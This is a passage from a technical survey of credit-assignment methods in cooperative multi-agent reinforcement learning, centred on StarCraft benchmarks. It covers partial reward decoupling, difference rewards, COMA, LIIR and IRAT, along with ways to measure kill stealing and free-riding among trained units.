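According to the same notes, the action divergences from the earlier StarCraft runs are distorted by differences in which actions are available to each unit. If one unit can attack an enemy and another can't, their action probabilities differ even if the network would treat both identically in the same position. The earlier abstract nevertheless gives values of 0.134 and 0.040 for SMACv2, a ratio of more than three to one. The July paper uses a different battle and reports values above 1, with a ratio of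 only 1.15.

### Tribal Village with 48 agents

Tribal Village is used again in the July paper, with a larger team of 48 agents. The agents share one recurrent policy and act at the same time on a map of open ground, forest, desert and rock. They forage for gold and ore, build, and compete for resources.

Agents with individual rewards reached 73.8% of a scripted policy's return and agents with shared rewards reached 58.4%, yet the two groups won equally often. With 48 agents, each agent's own contribution makes up only about 2% of the team average, so the shared reward plausibly made productive work harder to learn.

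The win rates were equal, so the additional return did not produce more victories. An agent can collect more reward without improving the team's chances of winning.

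## Training methods that use individual signals for a team goal

In Tribal Village, agents with individual rewards collected more reward but won no more often. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by using individual rewards as information while still training agents to raise the team's total reward. None of them counted stolen kills, but their formulas show what a marine could gain by stealing one.

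### Partial reward decoupling

In *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) considered a team in which each agent has its own reward and all agents maximise the sum. An agent's action often affects only some of its teammates. If a marine on the left flank can't affect the future reward of a marine on the right, including that reward in the left marine's learning signal only adds noise.

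Partial reward decoupling trains agent $i$ only on the summed rewards of the agents whose expected future rewards depend on its current action. These agents, including agent $i$ itself, form its relevant set, $R_i$, which can change at every time step.

Leaving out the reward of a teammate the agent doesn't affect does not change what the agent learns on average. That teammate's expected reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it pushes up the probability of every action equally. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel out.

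Suppose two marines are in each other's relevant sets and are rewarded under the SMAClite rule, and an enemy has 3 hit points left. The marine that fires the last shot earns 13 points and the other earns nothing. Both marines learn from the sum of their rewards, which is 13 whichever one gets the kill, so neither gains by stealing it. For the same reason, neither gains by waiting in the shoot-or-wait example.

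A marine's relevant set includes, by definition, any teammate whose reward its actions affect. A teammate whose kills it can steal therefore belongs in the set, and stealing can benefit the marine only if the method mistakenly leaves that teammate out.

### When the relevant set is wrong

The agents have to estimate their relevant sets. During training, a critic network predicts each agent's future reward from the states and actions of the whole team, giving each teammate's input an attention weight. Freed and colleagues drop a teammate from an agent's update when the weight linking the agent's action to that teammate's reward falls below a threshold.

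Mistakenly including a teammate's reward in an agent's update only adds some noise, but mistakenly leaving it out changes the agent's goal. If the first marine's update leaves out the second marine's reward, taking a 10-point kill bonus from the second marine raises the first marine's sum by 10, as it would for a greedy agent.

This mistake is most likely early in training, when the critic has learned little. Freed and colleagues therefore began with a threshold of zero, which includes every agent, and raised it to 0.01 over the first 15,000 episodes.

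Kapoor and colleagues combined the method with MAPPO in 2024 and added a "soft" version that replaces the cut-off with weights. An agent's own reward has a weight of 1, and teammate $j$'s reward has the attention weight $w_{ji}$, which is usually smaller. Moving a bonus $B$ from agent $j$ to agent $i$ therefore changes agent $i$'s weighted sum by

$$B\,(1 - w_{ji})$$

If the weights each marine assigns to its four teammates sum to 1, as is usual for attention, they average 0.25. Stealing a 10-point bonus would then be worth 7.5 points on average, so the soft version reduces the incentive to steal but does not remove it.

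### The update rule and its noise

At each time step, the MAPPO version compares what an agent's relevant set earned with what the critic expected:

$$\delta_{i,t} = \sum_{j \in R_i(s_t)} r_t^{(j)} + \gamma V_i(s_{t+1}) - V_i(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{i,t+l}$$

Here $V_i$ is the critic's prediction of the set's future reward, which also takes the teammates' actions as input. $\hat{A}_{i,t}$, the advantage, adds up the surprises that follow an action, with less weight on later ones. Kapoor and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The agent then changes its policy to increase

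$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely, but with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the agent gains nothing from raising its probability by more than 20% in one round of updates. Ordinary MAPPO uses the same rule with everyone's reward in the sum.

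The formula for $\delta$ counts a later reward only if the teammate that earns it is still in the relevant set when the reward arrives. A marine that wears an enemy down and then runs to the far side of the map could therefore lose credit for a kill that its shots made possible. Freed and colleagues' original version avoids this problem because it fixes the set when the agent acts and counts everything those teammates earn afterwards.

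Decoupling is mainly meant to reduce noise. Kapoor and colleagues write that the variance of an agent's update grows roughly linearly with team size, although that holds only when the errors in the estimates are independent. If a marine in a team of ten takes an action that affects only itself and two others, decoupling would reduce the variance from $10v$ to $3v$ with independent errors, and from $100v$ to $9v$ with perfectly correlated ones, where $v$ is the variance of a single estimate. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, also found that variance rises rapidly with the number of agents. They kept every reward in the sum but derived the baseline (the expected reward that an algorithm subtracts) that minimises variance. This baseline improved both COMA and a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation in StarCraft.

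Freed and colleagues measured the effect of decoupling in a task with 30 agents, each of which earns reward when its partner moves towards a goal. Each agent's action affects only one of the 30 rewards, so decoupling would cut variance thirtyfold if the errors were independent. Late in training, it cut variance more than tenfold.

### Tests of partial reward decoupling

Another of Freed and colleagues' tasks resembles kill stealing more closely. Two teams cross a square, each with its own goal region. An agent earns reward for reaching either region, but if it enters the other team's region, every member of that team is penalized. The wrong region is closer about half the time, so an agent can often gain by harming the other team. Greedy agents learned a very poor strategy for the group, and agents with partial reward decoupling reached a higher total reward than agents that summed everyone's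 rewards.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the MAPPO version on three SMAClite battles: five marines against six, ten against eleven, and three Stalkers and five Zealots against an identical team. They trained each method with five random seeds. The soft version earned the highest average reward in all three battles, ahead of ordinary MAPPO, COMA and QMIX.

It is hard to tell from these results whether decoupling was responsible. In a single firefight, nearly every marine's shots affect how long its teammates live and how much reward they can get, so a correct relevant set would include most of the team and remove little noise. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method may help little in such tasks. They measured gradient variance in three other environments but not in StarCraft.

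The soft weights could also have helped by making the agents partly greedy. A marine trained with full weight on its own reward and a quarter weight on its teammates' rewards gets a clearer signal about its own shots. The StarCraft comparison does not test this explanation, because it includes no marines trained only on their own reward. It also reports reward rather than win rates, and does not specify how the reward was split between units.

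Kapoor and colleagues also adapted the method to a shared reward. They divide the team's return among the agents in proportion to the average attention each agent's action receives. If the averages are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, a return of 20 is split into 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Average attention is a rough measure of influence, whether helpful or harmful, so a marine that keeps blocking its teammates' path could attract attention and receive a large share.

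### Difference rewards

A difference reward measures how much the team would have lost if one agent had acted differently. Foerster and colleagues write it as

$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, c_i))$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ contains all the agents' actions, $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ contains the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action such as standing still. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ actually did, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward in that time step. An idle marine receives nothing for its teammates' shots.

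Suppose two marines fire together and each shot deals 6 damage. The team earns a point for each hit point removed and 10 for a kill:

| Enemy's hit points | Team reward if both fire | Team reward if one fires | Each marine's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

When the enemy has 9 hit points, neither marine can kill it alone, so each receives credit for the whole bonus. Their difference rewards add up to 26, although the team earns 19. When the enemy has 6 hit points, either shot is enough to kill it, so both marines receive nothing, although the team earns 16 and one of them has to fire. Difference rewards can therefore add up to more or less than the team's reward, whereas Shapley values always add up to the total.

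The zeros are still useful for learning. Either marine could have fired at a fresh enemy instead and earned a difference reward of 6, so the rule discourages overkill. But it doesn't determine which marine should switch, and if both do, the wounded enemy survives.

Difference rewards also remove most of the incentive to wait for a kill. In the case with 9 hit points, a marine that fires with its teammate immediately receives a reward of 13. If it waits for its teammate's shot and then removes the last 3 hit points, it also receives 13, but a step later and after the enemy has had another chance to fire.

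A marine trained on difference rewards can still gain by taking a kill early. Suppose one enemy has 3 hit points left and a fresh enemy is also in range. One marine is ready to fire, and its teammate is reloading and will shoot whichever enemy the first marine leaves. The first marine receives a difference reward of 13 for finishing the wounded enemy or 6 for shooting the fresh one. The order hardly matters for the team. With the usual discount of 0.99, the two shots are worth 13 + 0.99 × 6 = 18.94 if the marines shoot the wounded enemy first and 6 + 0.99 × 13 = 18.87 if they shoot the fresh one first. Killing the wounded enemy sooner also prevents some damage, but a difference reward computed at each step gives the first marine 7 extra points regardless of how much damage it prevents.

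### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Calculating a difference reward exactly requires rerunning a moment of the battle with one action changed. Foerster and colleagues note that this isn't possible in StarCraft, because researchers cannot freely reset the game to any state and replay it. It is also unclear which default action to use. COMA replaces both the rerun and the default action with a critic that estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, the team's expected return after a set of actions:

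$$A_i(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi_i(u' \mid \tau_i)\,Q(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, u'))$$

The second term is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages over the actions agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. $\tau_i$ is what the agent has seen and done so far.

In the case with 9 hit points, suppose a marine fires with probability 0.8 and its teammate always fires. If we count only the immediate reward, the team gets 19 if the marine fires and 6 if it waits. The baseline is 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 6 = 16.4, so firing has an advantage of 2.6 and waiting has an advantage of −10.4. The marine will learn to fire more often, and the advantage of firing will shrink towards zero as its probability approaches 1.

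COMA's baseline does not depend on the action the agent chose, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The agents still maximise the team's return, and a marine gains nothing merely by taking a kill from a teammate. Because $Q$ includes later rewards, COMA also handles the choice between the wounded and the fresh enemy better than a step-by-step difference reward. Ignoring the benefit of an earlier kill, an accurate critic would assign the two shots values of 18.94 and 18.87.

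Foerster and colleagues ran 35 trials of each method in the original StarCraft, and the table shows the percentage of battles won. The script sends units forward and focuses their fire on one enemy at a time. The method in the third column uses a central critic like COMA's but subtracts an ordinary prediction of the return, so comparing the two isolates the effect of COMA's counterfactual baseline.

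| Equal armies on both sides | Script | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 Wraiths (flying units) | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots | 63 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline helped in all four battles, by 4 to 10 percentage points, though the two methods' 95% intervals overlap in three of them. COMA still did worse than the script in the mixed battle.

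These results make COMA's 1% win rates in SMAC two years later more surprising. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed the low win rates to inefficient use of data, but Freed and colleagues' experiments suggest another cause. In a simpler version of their paired task with eight agents, COMA did worse than a method that used the same team reward with no special credit assignment. That method estimated the advantage mainly from rewards the agents had actually received, whereas COMA relies heavily on its critic. If the critic misjudges the value of an alternative action, COMA will assign the wrong credit even if its formula is sound.

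### LIDR

Yang, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Individual Difference Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate difference rewards directly. Their method, LIDR, predicts the team's immediate reward, $\hat{R}$, from the state of the battle, one agent's observation and that agent's action. It averages over what the teammates might do. Each agent then receives

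$$R_i = r + D_i, \qquad D_i = \hat{R}(s, o_i, a_i) - \max_a \hat{R}(s, o_i, a)$$

$D_i$ compares the agent's action with its best available action rather than a default one, so it is zero when the agent picks the best action and a penalty otherwise.

In the earlier example, a marine can shoot a wounded enemy with 3 hit points or a fresh one. Its teammate will shoot the wounded enemy in the same time step with probability $p$, and otherwise won't fire. The team can expect 13 points if the marine shoots the wounded enemy and $6 + 13p$ if it shoots the fresh one. Compared with shooting the wounded enemy, shooting the fresh one earns the team 7 points less if the teammate doesn't fire and 6 points more if it does. The marine should leave the kill to its teammate when $p$ is above 7/13, or about 54%.

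LIDR is less suited to sacrifices. A marine that moves forward to draw fire when it could have dealt 6 damage forgoes 6 points of shared reward and also receives a penalty of 6. The immediate loss therefore counts twice, while the benefit reaches the marine only later, through the team's reward.

Yang and colleagues tested LIDR on six SMAC battles for about 4 million time steps. In all six, it won more often than MAPPO, COMA and three other methods. The two hardest battles were six Zealots against 24 Zerglings and a mixed Protoss battle in which the enemy had an extra Zealot. LIDR won about 40% of the time in these, and every other method failed. Yang and colleagues say the individual rewards made the agents behave differently from one another and explore better, but they did not measure those differences or test LIDR without the penalty.

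### Learning the individual rewards

LIIR, which Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, introduced, leaves it to the training process to discover what each agent should receive. A network with parameters $\eta$ produces an extra reward for each agent at each time step, and training proceeds on two levels:

$$r_{i,t}^{\text{mixed}} = r_t + \lambda\,r_{i,t}^{\text{learned}}(\eta)$$

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i^{\text{mixed}}, \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J^{\text{team}}(\theta')$$

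On the first level, each agent adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_i$ to earn more of the mixed reward. On the second, the algorithm estimates how a change to the learned rewards would have changed those new policies and, through them, the team's return. It then adjusts the reward parameters $\eta$ to raise that return. The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The learned reward can favour last shots for a while. If marines responded by holding their fire, enemies would live longer and the team's return would fall, so the second level should reduce the reward for last shots. But to do this, the algorithm has to detect the effect of one small policy change on a noisy team return, which is another credit assignment problem, now at the second level.

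Du and colleagues reported better results than COMA and QMIX in four StarCraft battles. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) pointed out that many of the agents' learned reward curves overlapped, which would mean the rewards weren't really individual. In their reply, Du and colleagues attributed the overlap to agents having similar observations. They also reported that the learned reward for attacking tended to be low when a unit's health was below half. A reward based on damage alone doesn't discourage a wounded unit from attacking.

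Du and colleagues gave the learned reward a weight of only $\lambda = 0.01$ and found that other weights made little difference. In *AIIR-MIX*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed weight with a network that varies how it combines the team and learned rewards during the battle. They reported that this method had higher average win rates than LIIR and QMIX.

### The 2025 results for LIIR

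LIIR did less well in later tests. Mai, Yin and colleagues compared it with newer methods on six SMAC battles, including five marines against six, and found that it "performs poorly on all SMAC maps" (*Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, 2025). They suggest that learning becomes unstable when nothing limits the learned rewards, particularly when the environment already gives frequent rewards.

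The paper's own method, CoDiCon, keeps the two levels but makes teammates compete. It pushes the learned rewards towards a fixed ranking in which 20% of the values are positive and 80% are negative. In a team of five, one marine's reward would be near the positive value and the other four marines' rewards would be near negative ones. CoDiCon did best in most of the six battles.

This could easily encourage stealing, since one agent can move up the ranking only if another moves down. The second level again guards against this by adjusting the rewards to raise the team's return. Mai and colleagues did not look for stolen kills, but they plotted the learned rewards during a football attack. The player who dribbled, the player who passed close to the defenders in support, and the eventual scorer all received more than a teammate far from the play. When the shot came, the rewards of all three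 rose, whereas a last-touch rule would have given the scorer all the credit.

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that LIIR works in easier battles. With frequent rewards, it won nearly every battle with three, four or five marines on each side, as most methods did. It failed only when two marines faced one Zealot. Most of the six battles that Mai and colleagues tested are harder, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

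Wu and colleagues' method, LIGHT, bases individual rewards on rules that resemble human advice. They extract the rules from recorded play with decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes-or-no questions. One rule for the three-marine battle favours moving over attacking when a marine has fewer than 15 hit points or has nothing it can attack. Each agent's reward is

$$r_t^i = -\left\lVert \phi(\mathcal{H}(o_t^i)) - \phi(A_t^i) \right\rVert_2$$

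where $\mathcal{H}$ gives the rule's preferences among the actions, $A_t^i$ gives the agent's, and $\phi$ converts both into a comparable form. If the rule puts 80% on moving and 20% on attacking and the agent does the reverse, the distance is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2}$, or about 0.85, and the reward is −0.85. Complete agreement gives zero.

This reward doesn't depend on damage or kills, so a marine can't increase it by taking the last shot at an enemy. It could encourage free-riding if the rules are too cautious, because a wounded marine that keeps retreating would be following them perfectly. LIGHT limits this risk by also training the agents on the team's reward.

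In one replay of a battle against a Zealot, LIGHT gave a larger individual reward to the marine that drew fire and attacked, and a smaller one to its teammate after the teammate stopped firing and fell behind. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often LIGHT rewards working marines more than idle ones.

LIGHT's advantage appeared when Wu and colleagues removed the reward for damage, leaving only rewards for kills, allied deaths and victory. It then did better than LIIR, QMIX and three other methods in all four small battles, with five seeds each. LIGHT did worse when random preferences replaced its rules, so the content of the rules mattered. The results do not cover battles as difficult as five marines against six.

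### Separate individual and team policies

The simplest way to combine the team's reward with each marine's own is to add them, but this does not prevent stealing. A marine that takes a 10-point bonus from a teammate leaves the team's reward unchanged and raises its own by 10.

In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the individual and team rewards separate by giving each agent two policies. In their method, IRAT, the individual policy, $\pi_i$, learns from the agent's own reward and chooses the agent's actions during training. The team policy, $\hat{\pi}_i$, learns from the same games but is trained to increase the team's reward. After training, the agent uses only the team policy.

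Each policy's objective includes a penalty for differing from the other:

$$J_i = J_i^{\text{individual}} - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\hat{\pi}_i, \pi_i), \qquad \hat{J}_i = \hat{J}_i^{\text{team}} - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_i, \hat{\pi}_i)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Early in training, $\beta$ is large and $\alpha$ is small, so the team policy stays close to the individual one and learns basic skills. Later, $\beta$ shrinks and $\alpha$ grows, and the individual policy moves towards the team policy. IRAT also makes larger changes to the individual policy when they bring it closer to the team policy than when they move it away.

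In StarCraft, the individual policy might learn to wait to take the last shot. The team policy, trained on the same battles, would learn to shoot because waiting delays kills and lowers the team's reward. As $\alpha$ grew, the team policy would pull the individual policy away from waiting.

However, the two policies must stay similar. Suppose the individual policy waits 80% of the time and shoots 20% of the time, while the team policy does the reverse. When the team policy learns from the individual policy's games, it weights each action by its own probability of taking that action divided by the individual policy's. The weight is 4 for shooting and 0.25 for waiting. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a successful shot no longer makes the team policy shoot more, and a harmful wait no longer makes it wait less. The KL penalties keep the policies close enough for learning to continue.

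### IRAT's experiments

Wang and colleagues tested IRAT outside StarCraft, beginning with small simulated tasks in which the individual rewards were helpful, misleading or in direct conflict with the team's goal. In the last case, three agents had to reach a landmark smaller than themselves at the same time. They could only do this by colliding, but each agent lost individual reward when it collided with another. Agents trained with IRAT earned by far the most team reward, and they collided more often than agents trained only on individual rewards.

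In the largest experiment, agents controlled four outfield players attacking in one half of a football pitch. The team received 1 point for a goal and nothing otherwise. Individual rewards covered positioning, shooting, passing and winning or losing the ball. Wang and colleagues trained each method for 50 million steps with four seeds and measured the average number of goals in games of 3,000 steps.

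IRAT reached 6 goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. The agents trained only on the team's reward caught up near the end of training. Individual rewards therefore made learning much faster but did not improve the final result.

None of the methods taught the players to rely on passing. The players dribbled into the penalty area and shot, which was enough to beat the scripted opponents. One player could probably do much of the work while the others contributed little, so the experiment is a better test of learning from rare rewards than of teamwork.

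Agents trained only on their individual rewards scored far more early on than agents trained on team rewards. After about 15 million steps, the individually rewarded agents' scores began to fall, apparently because they had found ways to earn more individual reward without scoring. Agents that switched from individual to team rewards at 20 million steps then began to improve again.

In the football experiment, agents with individual rewards were ahead of those with the team reward after 10 million steps, but behind after the full 50 million. The same might happen in the Softmax comparison in SMACv2, where agents with individual rewards were ahead after 4 million steps. Football is a different game with different rewards, so the number of steps before the lead changes does not carry over.

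## Measuring kill stealing and free-riding

Most of the experiments so far report win rates or total reward. Neither shows whether an agent stole a kill or a marine sat idle, because a team can win and earn the same total either way. A low win rate doesn't show the cause either, because agents that steal kills, free-ride or have learned very little may all lose more often.

No published study appears to count last hits, each unit's share of the damage, or idle units in SMAC, SMACv2, SMAClite or SMAX. *HLSMAC* (2025), a newer StarCraft benchmark for broader strategy, comes fairly close. In one of its battles, it measures the total damage that allied Zealots deal to an enemy Command Center and the proportion of Zealots that survive. Both measures describe the group, so the damage total would be 400 whether four Zealots dealt 100 each or one dealt all 400 while the others did nothing. The Softmax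 measures of effective rank, action divergence and role information show how much agents differ, but not which of them contribute.

### A battle log with three marines

A log of every shot would allow much better measures. Suppose three allied marines, A, B and C, fight two enemy marines that come into range one after the other. All the marines reload at the same speed, so the fight proceeds in rounds.

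A fires in all ten rounds. C has the first enemy in range from the start but holds its fire for seven rounds, until A has reduced that enemy to 3 hit points. C kills it in the eighth round. B has been walking from the far side of the map and arrives in the same round. All three then shoot at the second enemy, and B happens to fire the last shot in round ten.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an enemy in range | 10 | 3 | 10 |
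| Shots fired | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Shots withheld | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Damage dealt | 60 (67%) | 15 (17%) | 15 (17%) |
| Kills | 0 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |

B and C have the same share of the kills and the same share of the damage, so a researcher who compared kill share with damage share to detect kill stealing would suspect both marines equally. They differ only in that B fired at every opportunity and C withheld shots. C's waiting also hurt the team. If C had fired from the start, the first enemy would have died in round four instead of round eight and would have had up to four fewer shots at the allies.

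A unit withholds a shot when its weapon is ready and a living enemy is in range, but it doesn't fire. This is sometimes a good decision, such as when a badly wounded marine is retreating or a teammate's shot is already enough to kill the target. A fair count would leave out shots that would have been wasted and separate units that were moving from units that stood still.

Looking at when a marine withholds its shots can help distinguish kill stealing from free-riding. C fired the only time it could kill an enemy with a single shot, but on only two of its nine other opportunities. Over many battles, a marine that waits for kills should fire much more often when a single shot would kill than when it wouldn't. A marine that free-rides throughout should rarely fire in either case.

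Overkill is harder to interpret. The three marines fired 16 shots worth 96 points of damage at enemies with 90 hit points between them. The 6 wasted points were unavoidable, because each enemy takes eight shots to kill. Only overkill beyond this minimum suggests a problem, and even that could come from either marines competing for the last shot or ordinary bad coordination.

Judging free-riding by time out of combat would single out the wrong marine here. B had no enemy in range for seven of the ten rounds, while C had one in range throughout. The penalty Singh and colleagues used to discourage slacking might therefore fall on B, depending on how they define being involved in combat.

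Statistics for units that die early need a further correction. *RTSGameBench* (2026), which evaluates vision-language models in strategy games, converts many of its statistics into rates over the time each player was alive before comparing players. The same conversion works for units: a marine that deals 24 damage and dies after four rounds has the same rate, six damage per round, as one that deals 60 damage in ten.

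Even a corrected damage share undervalues units that protect others, such as the Zealots in the Softmax teams. In the Blizzard forum thread *Count hit points inflicted plus units killed count!*, a player makes the same objection to a proposal to count each unit's damage as well as its kills. Researchers should therefore record damage taken too.

### What StarCraft II records

Getting such a log out of SMAC is difficult. Programs that control StarCraft II receive a snapshot of every visible unit. According to sc2-proto's *Struct Unit*, each snapshot has fields for the unit's health, shield, orders, weapon cooldown and current target, but none for its kills or the damage it has dealt. The game's score data include damage only as a total, according to documentation on docs.rs.

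Michalski and colleagues explain that SMAC calculates damage by comparing each enemy's health before and after a step, which doesn't require identifying who fired.

A researcher can still infer most of the missing information. If a marine's weapon cooldown jumps from zero, the marine has just fired. Its current target or latest order shows which enemy it shot at, and the fall in that enemy's health gives the damage.

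This works well when one marine shoots one enemy, but it can fail in several ways:

- Two marines may fire at an enemy with 9 hit points between one snapshot and the next. The enemy disappears and both cooldowns jump, but the snapshots do not show who fired last.
- Some shots take time to arrive, so the target may lose health well after the cooldown jumps, or die from another shot first.
- A Colossus can hit several enemies with one attack, and a baneling dies in its own explosion, which leaves no cooldown to read.
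- Healing can hide damage. At SMAClite's rate of 9 health points per second, a medivac restores 4.5 points during one half-second decision, so an enemy that takes a 6-point hit appears to lose only 1.5.

Taking a snapshot after every game step instead of every eighth would resolve many of these cases. When two shots land in the same game step, the researcher could give each marine half the credit for the kill and check whether the conclusions change if either one gets all of it.

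Replays offer a more direct way to count last hits. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's code repository, includes a function that saves a replay of every battle since the game started. The documentation for sc2_datasets, a library for analysing replays, describes death events that include a field identifying the killer. Blizzard's replay decoder, *s2protocol* (2013), can read these events in replays from version 2.0.8 of the game onwards.

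However, the game also generates a death event when a unit disappears for other reasons, such as merging with another unit, according to sc2reader's *Tracker Events*. SMAC adds more of these events because it resets a battle by killing the survivors with a debugging command. SMAC's allied units are also modified copies of the normal ones, so a researcher would first have to check that the game correctly identifies them as killers.

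Replays do not contain a list of attacks, as David Joerg pointed out in *Detecting attacks and unit builds / birth in old sc2replay files* (2016), a discussion among users of a replay library. A researcher can't tell from last hits alone whether a marine dealt much of the earlier damage. But StarCraft II plays a replay by rerunning the battle from the recorded commands, so a researcher could take snapshots during the rerun and combine them with the death events. This would also work for old experiments if the researchers kept their replays and could still run the same version of the game.

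SMAClite avoids most of these difficulties because its code is open, so a researcher could add a line that records the attacker, the target and the health removed whenever a unit takes damage.

### Replacing one agent with an idle one

A different approach is to measure how much worse the team does without a particular agent. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, copy the game at every time step and rerun that step with one agent doing nothing. An agent's importance is the average loss of team reward:

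$$I_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - r_t^{-i}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's actual reward, $r_t^{-i}$ is the reward when agent $i$ does nothing for that one step, and $T$ is the number of steps. This is the difference reward again, but Mahjoub and colleagues use it to study agents rather than to train them.

Under this measure, the kill stealer scores higher than the honest finisher in the battle log. The scores here use SMAC's default reward in raw points, without the victory bonus. C gets nothing for the seven rounds it waited, then 13 points for the kill in round eight. In round nine, each marine gets 6 points. In round ten, the second enemy has 15 hit points and dies only because all three marines fire, so each gets 13 points, which brings C's total to 32.

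B gets 6, 6 and 13 points for the same three rounds, or 25 in all, and A gets 67. The test measures what each shot adds when a marine fires it, so it gives C the whole bonus for killing the first enemy. It also can't distinguish a marine waiting in range from one still walking, since doing nothing for one step changes no reward in either case.

Replacing an agent with an idle one for the whole battle would include effects on later rounds. It would not fully capture the agent's absence, though, because an idle marine can still draw enemy fire or get in a teammate's way. Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge that an inactive agent can also affect what the others observe and where they move. In SMAC, only dead units can take the no-operation action, so the idle agent would have to use the "stop" command.

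Mahjoub and colleagues applied their test to SMAClite. In MMM2, the battle with marines, marauders and a medivac, agents trained with MAPPO separated into groups of high and low importance, and units of the same type did not always end up in the same group. Mahjoub and colleagues explain that good play in MMM2 requires some marines to die early, after which they can't contribute. Their measure averages over the entire battle without adjusting for how long each unit was alive, so these marines could look like free-riders.

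Their results in Level-Based Foraging suggest free-riding more strongly. In this grid game, agents collect food, and some items require several agents to work together. When each of three agents had its own network, a small number of them did most of the useful work under two of the Q-learning methods, and the team performed worse than when all three shared a network. That comparison comes from a single training run, and an agent that had failed to learn the game would look the same as one that had learned to rely on its teammates.

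### Averaging over every possible team

Measuring importance by removing one agent at a time can make agents look idle when they are all working. Suppose any two marines fighting together always win a battle and one alone always loses. If three marines fight, the team still wins when any one of them stops, so each has an importance of zero.

The Shapley value, a method for dividing a group's earnings fairly, deals with this by considering every smaller team that an agent could have joined. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the standard formula:

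$$\Phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $C$ is a smaller team that doesn't include agent $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that team achieves. The agents' values add up to the full team's result. Agents that contribute equally get equal values, and an agent that never changes the result gets zero.

With three marines, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to joining nobody, 1/6 to joining each single teammate, and 1/3 to joining both. Let $v$ be the percentage of battles won. If all three marines fight, A changes nothing when it joins nobody, raises the win rate by 100 points when it joins either B or C, and changes nothing when it joins both:

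$$\Phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(100) + \tfrac{1}{6}(100) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = 33.3$$

Now suppose C never fights. A helps when it joins B, or B and C together, but not when it joins C alone:

$$\Phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(100) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(100) = 50$$

The full results are:

| | Loss of wins if removed (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three fight | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
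| C never fights | 100, 100, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |

The Shapley value identifies a marine that never fights, but it can miss a free-rider that fights only when a teammate is idle. If C behaves this way, every pair wins, just as it does when all three marines always fight, so C's value is 33.3. But in the battles the team actually plays, both teammates fight and C does nothing, which would be obvious from the log.

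Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. A team of five has 32 possible subgroups, and a team of ten has 1,024. Estimating one subgroup's win rate to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 1,000 battles. In a test by Mahjoub and colleagues, the calculation took about two hours for one time step with 20 agents. Their simpler measure needed far less computation and correlated strongly with Shapley values in two games, but neither was StarCraft.

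Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, reduced the computation by sampling random subgroups. With five agents and 1,000 samples per agent, it still took about ten hours on an ordinary six-core processor. They used this method to study Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples without exhausting the trees. One of six trained agents had a value close to zero. When they watched the game, they saw that this agent wandered without picking any apples. Removing it left the team's reward at about 450.

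That is good evidence of an idle agent, although it doesn't show why the agent was idle. The result also depends on what replaces the missing agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried replacements that did nothing, acted at random or copied another agent's actions. They judged doing nothing the most faithful, because randomly acting agents damaged the team's results. They also stress that Shapley values are averages over many games and can't explain a single game or action. The method therefore could not establish that a marine stole a particular kill.

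Researchers have used Shapley values in SMAC, but mainly to assign credit during training. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses them to train agents that have to work with unfamiliar teammates.

### Individual and shared rewards in air combat

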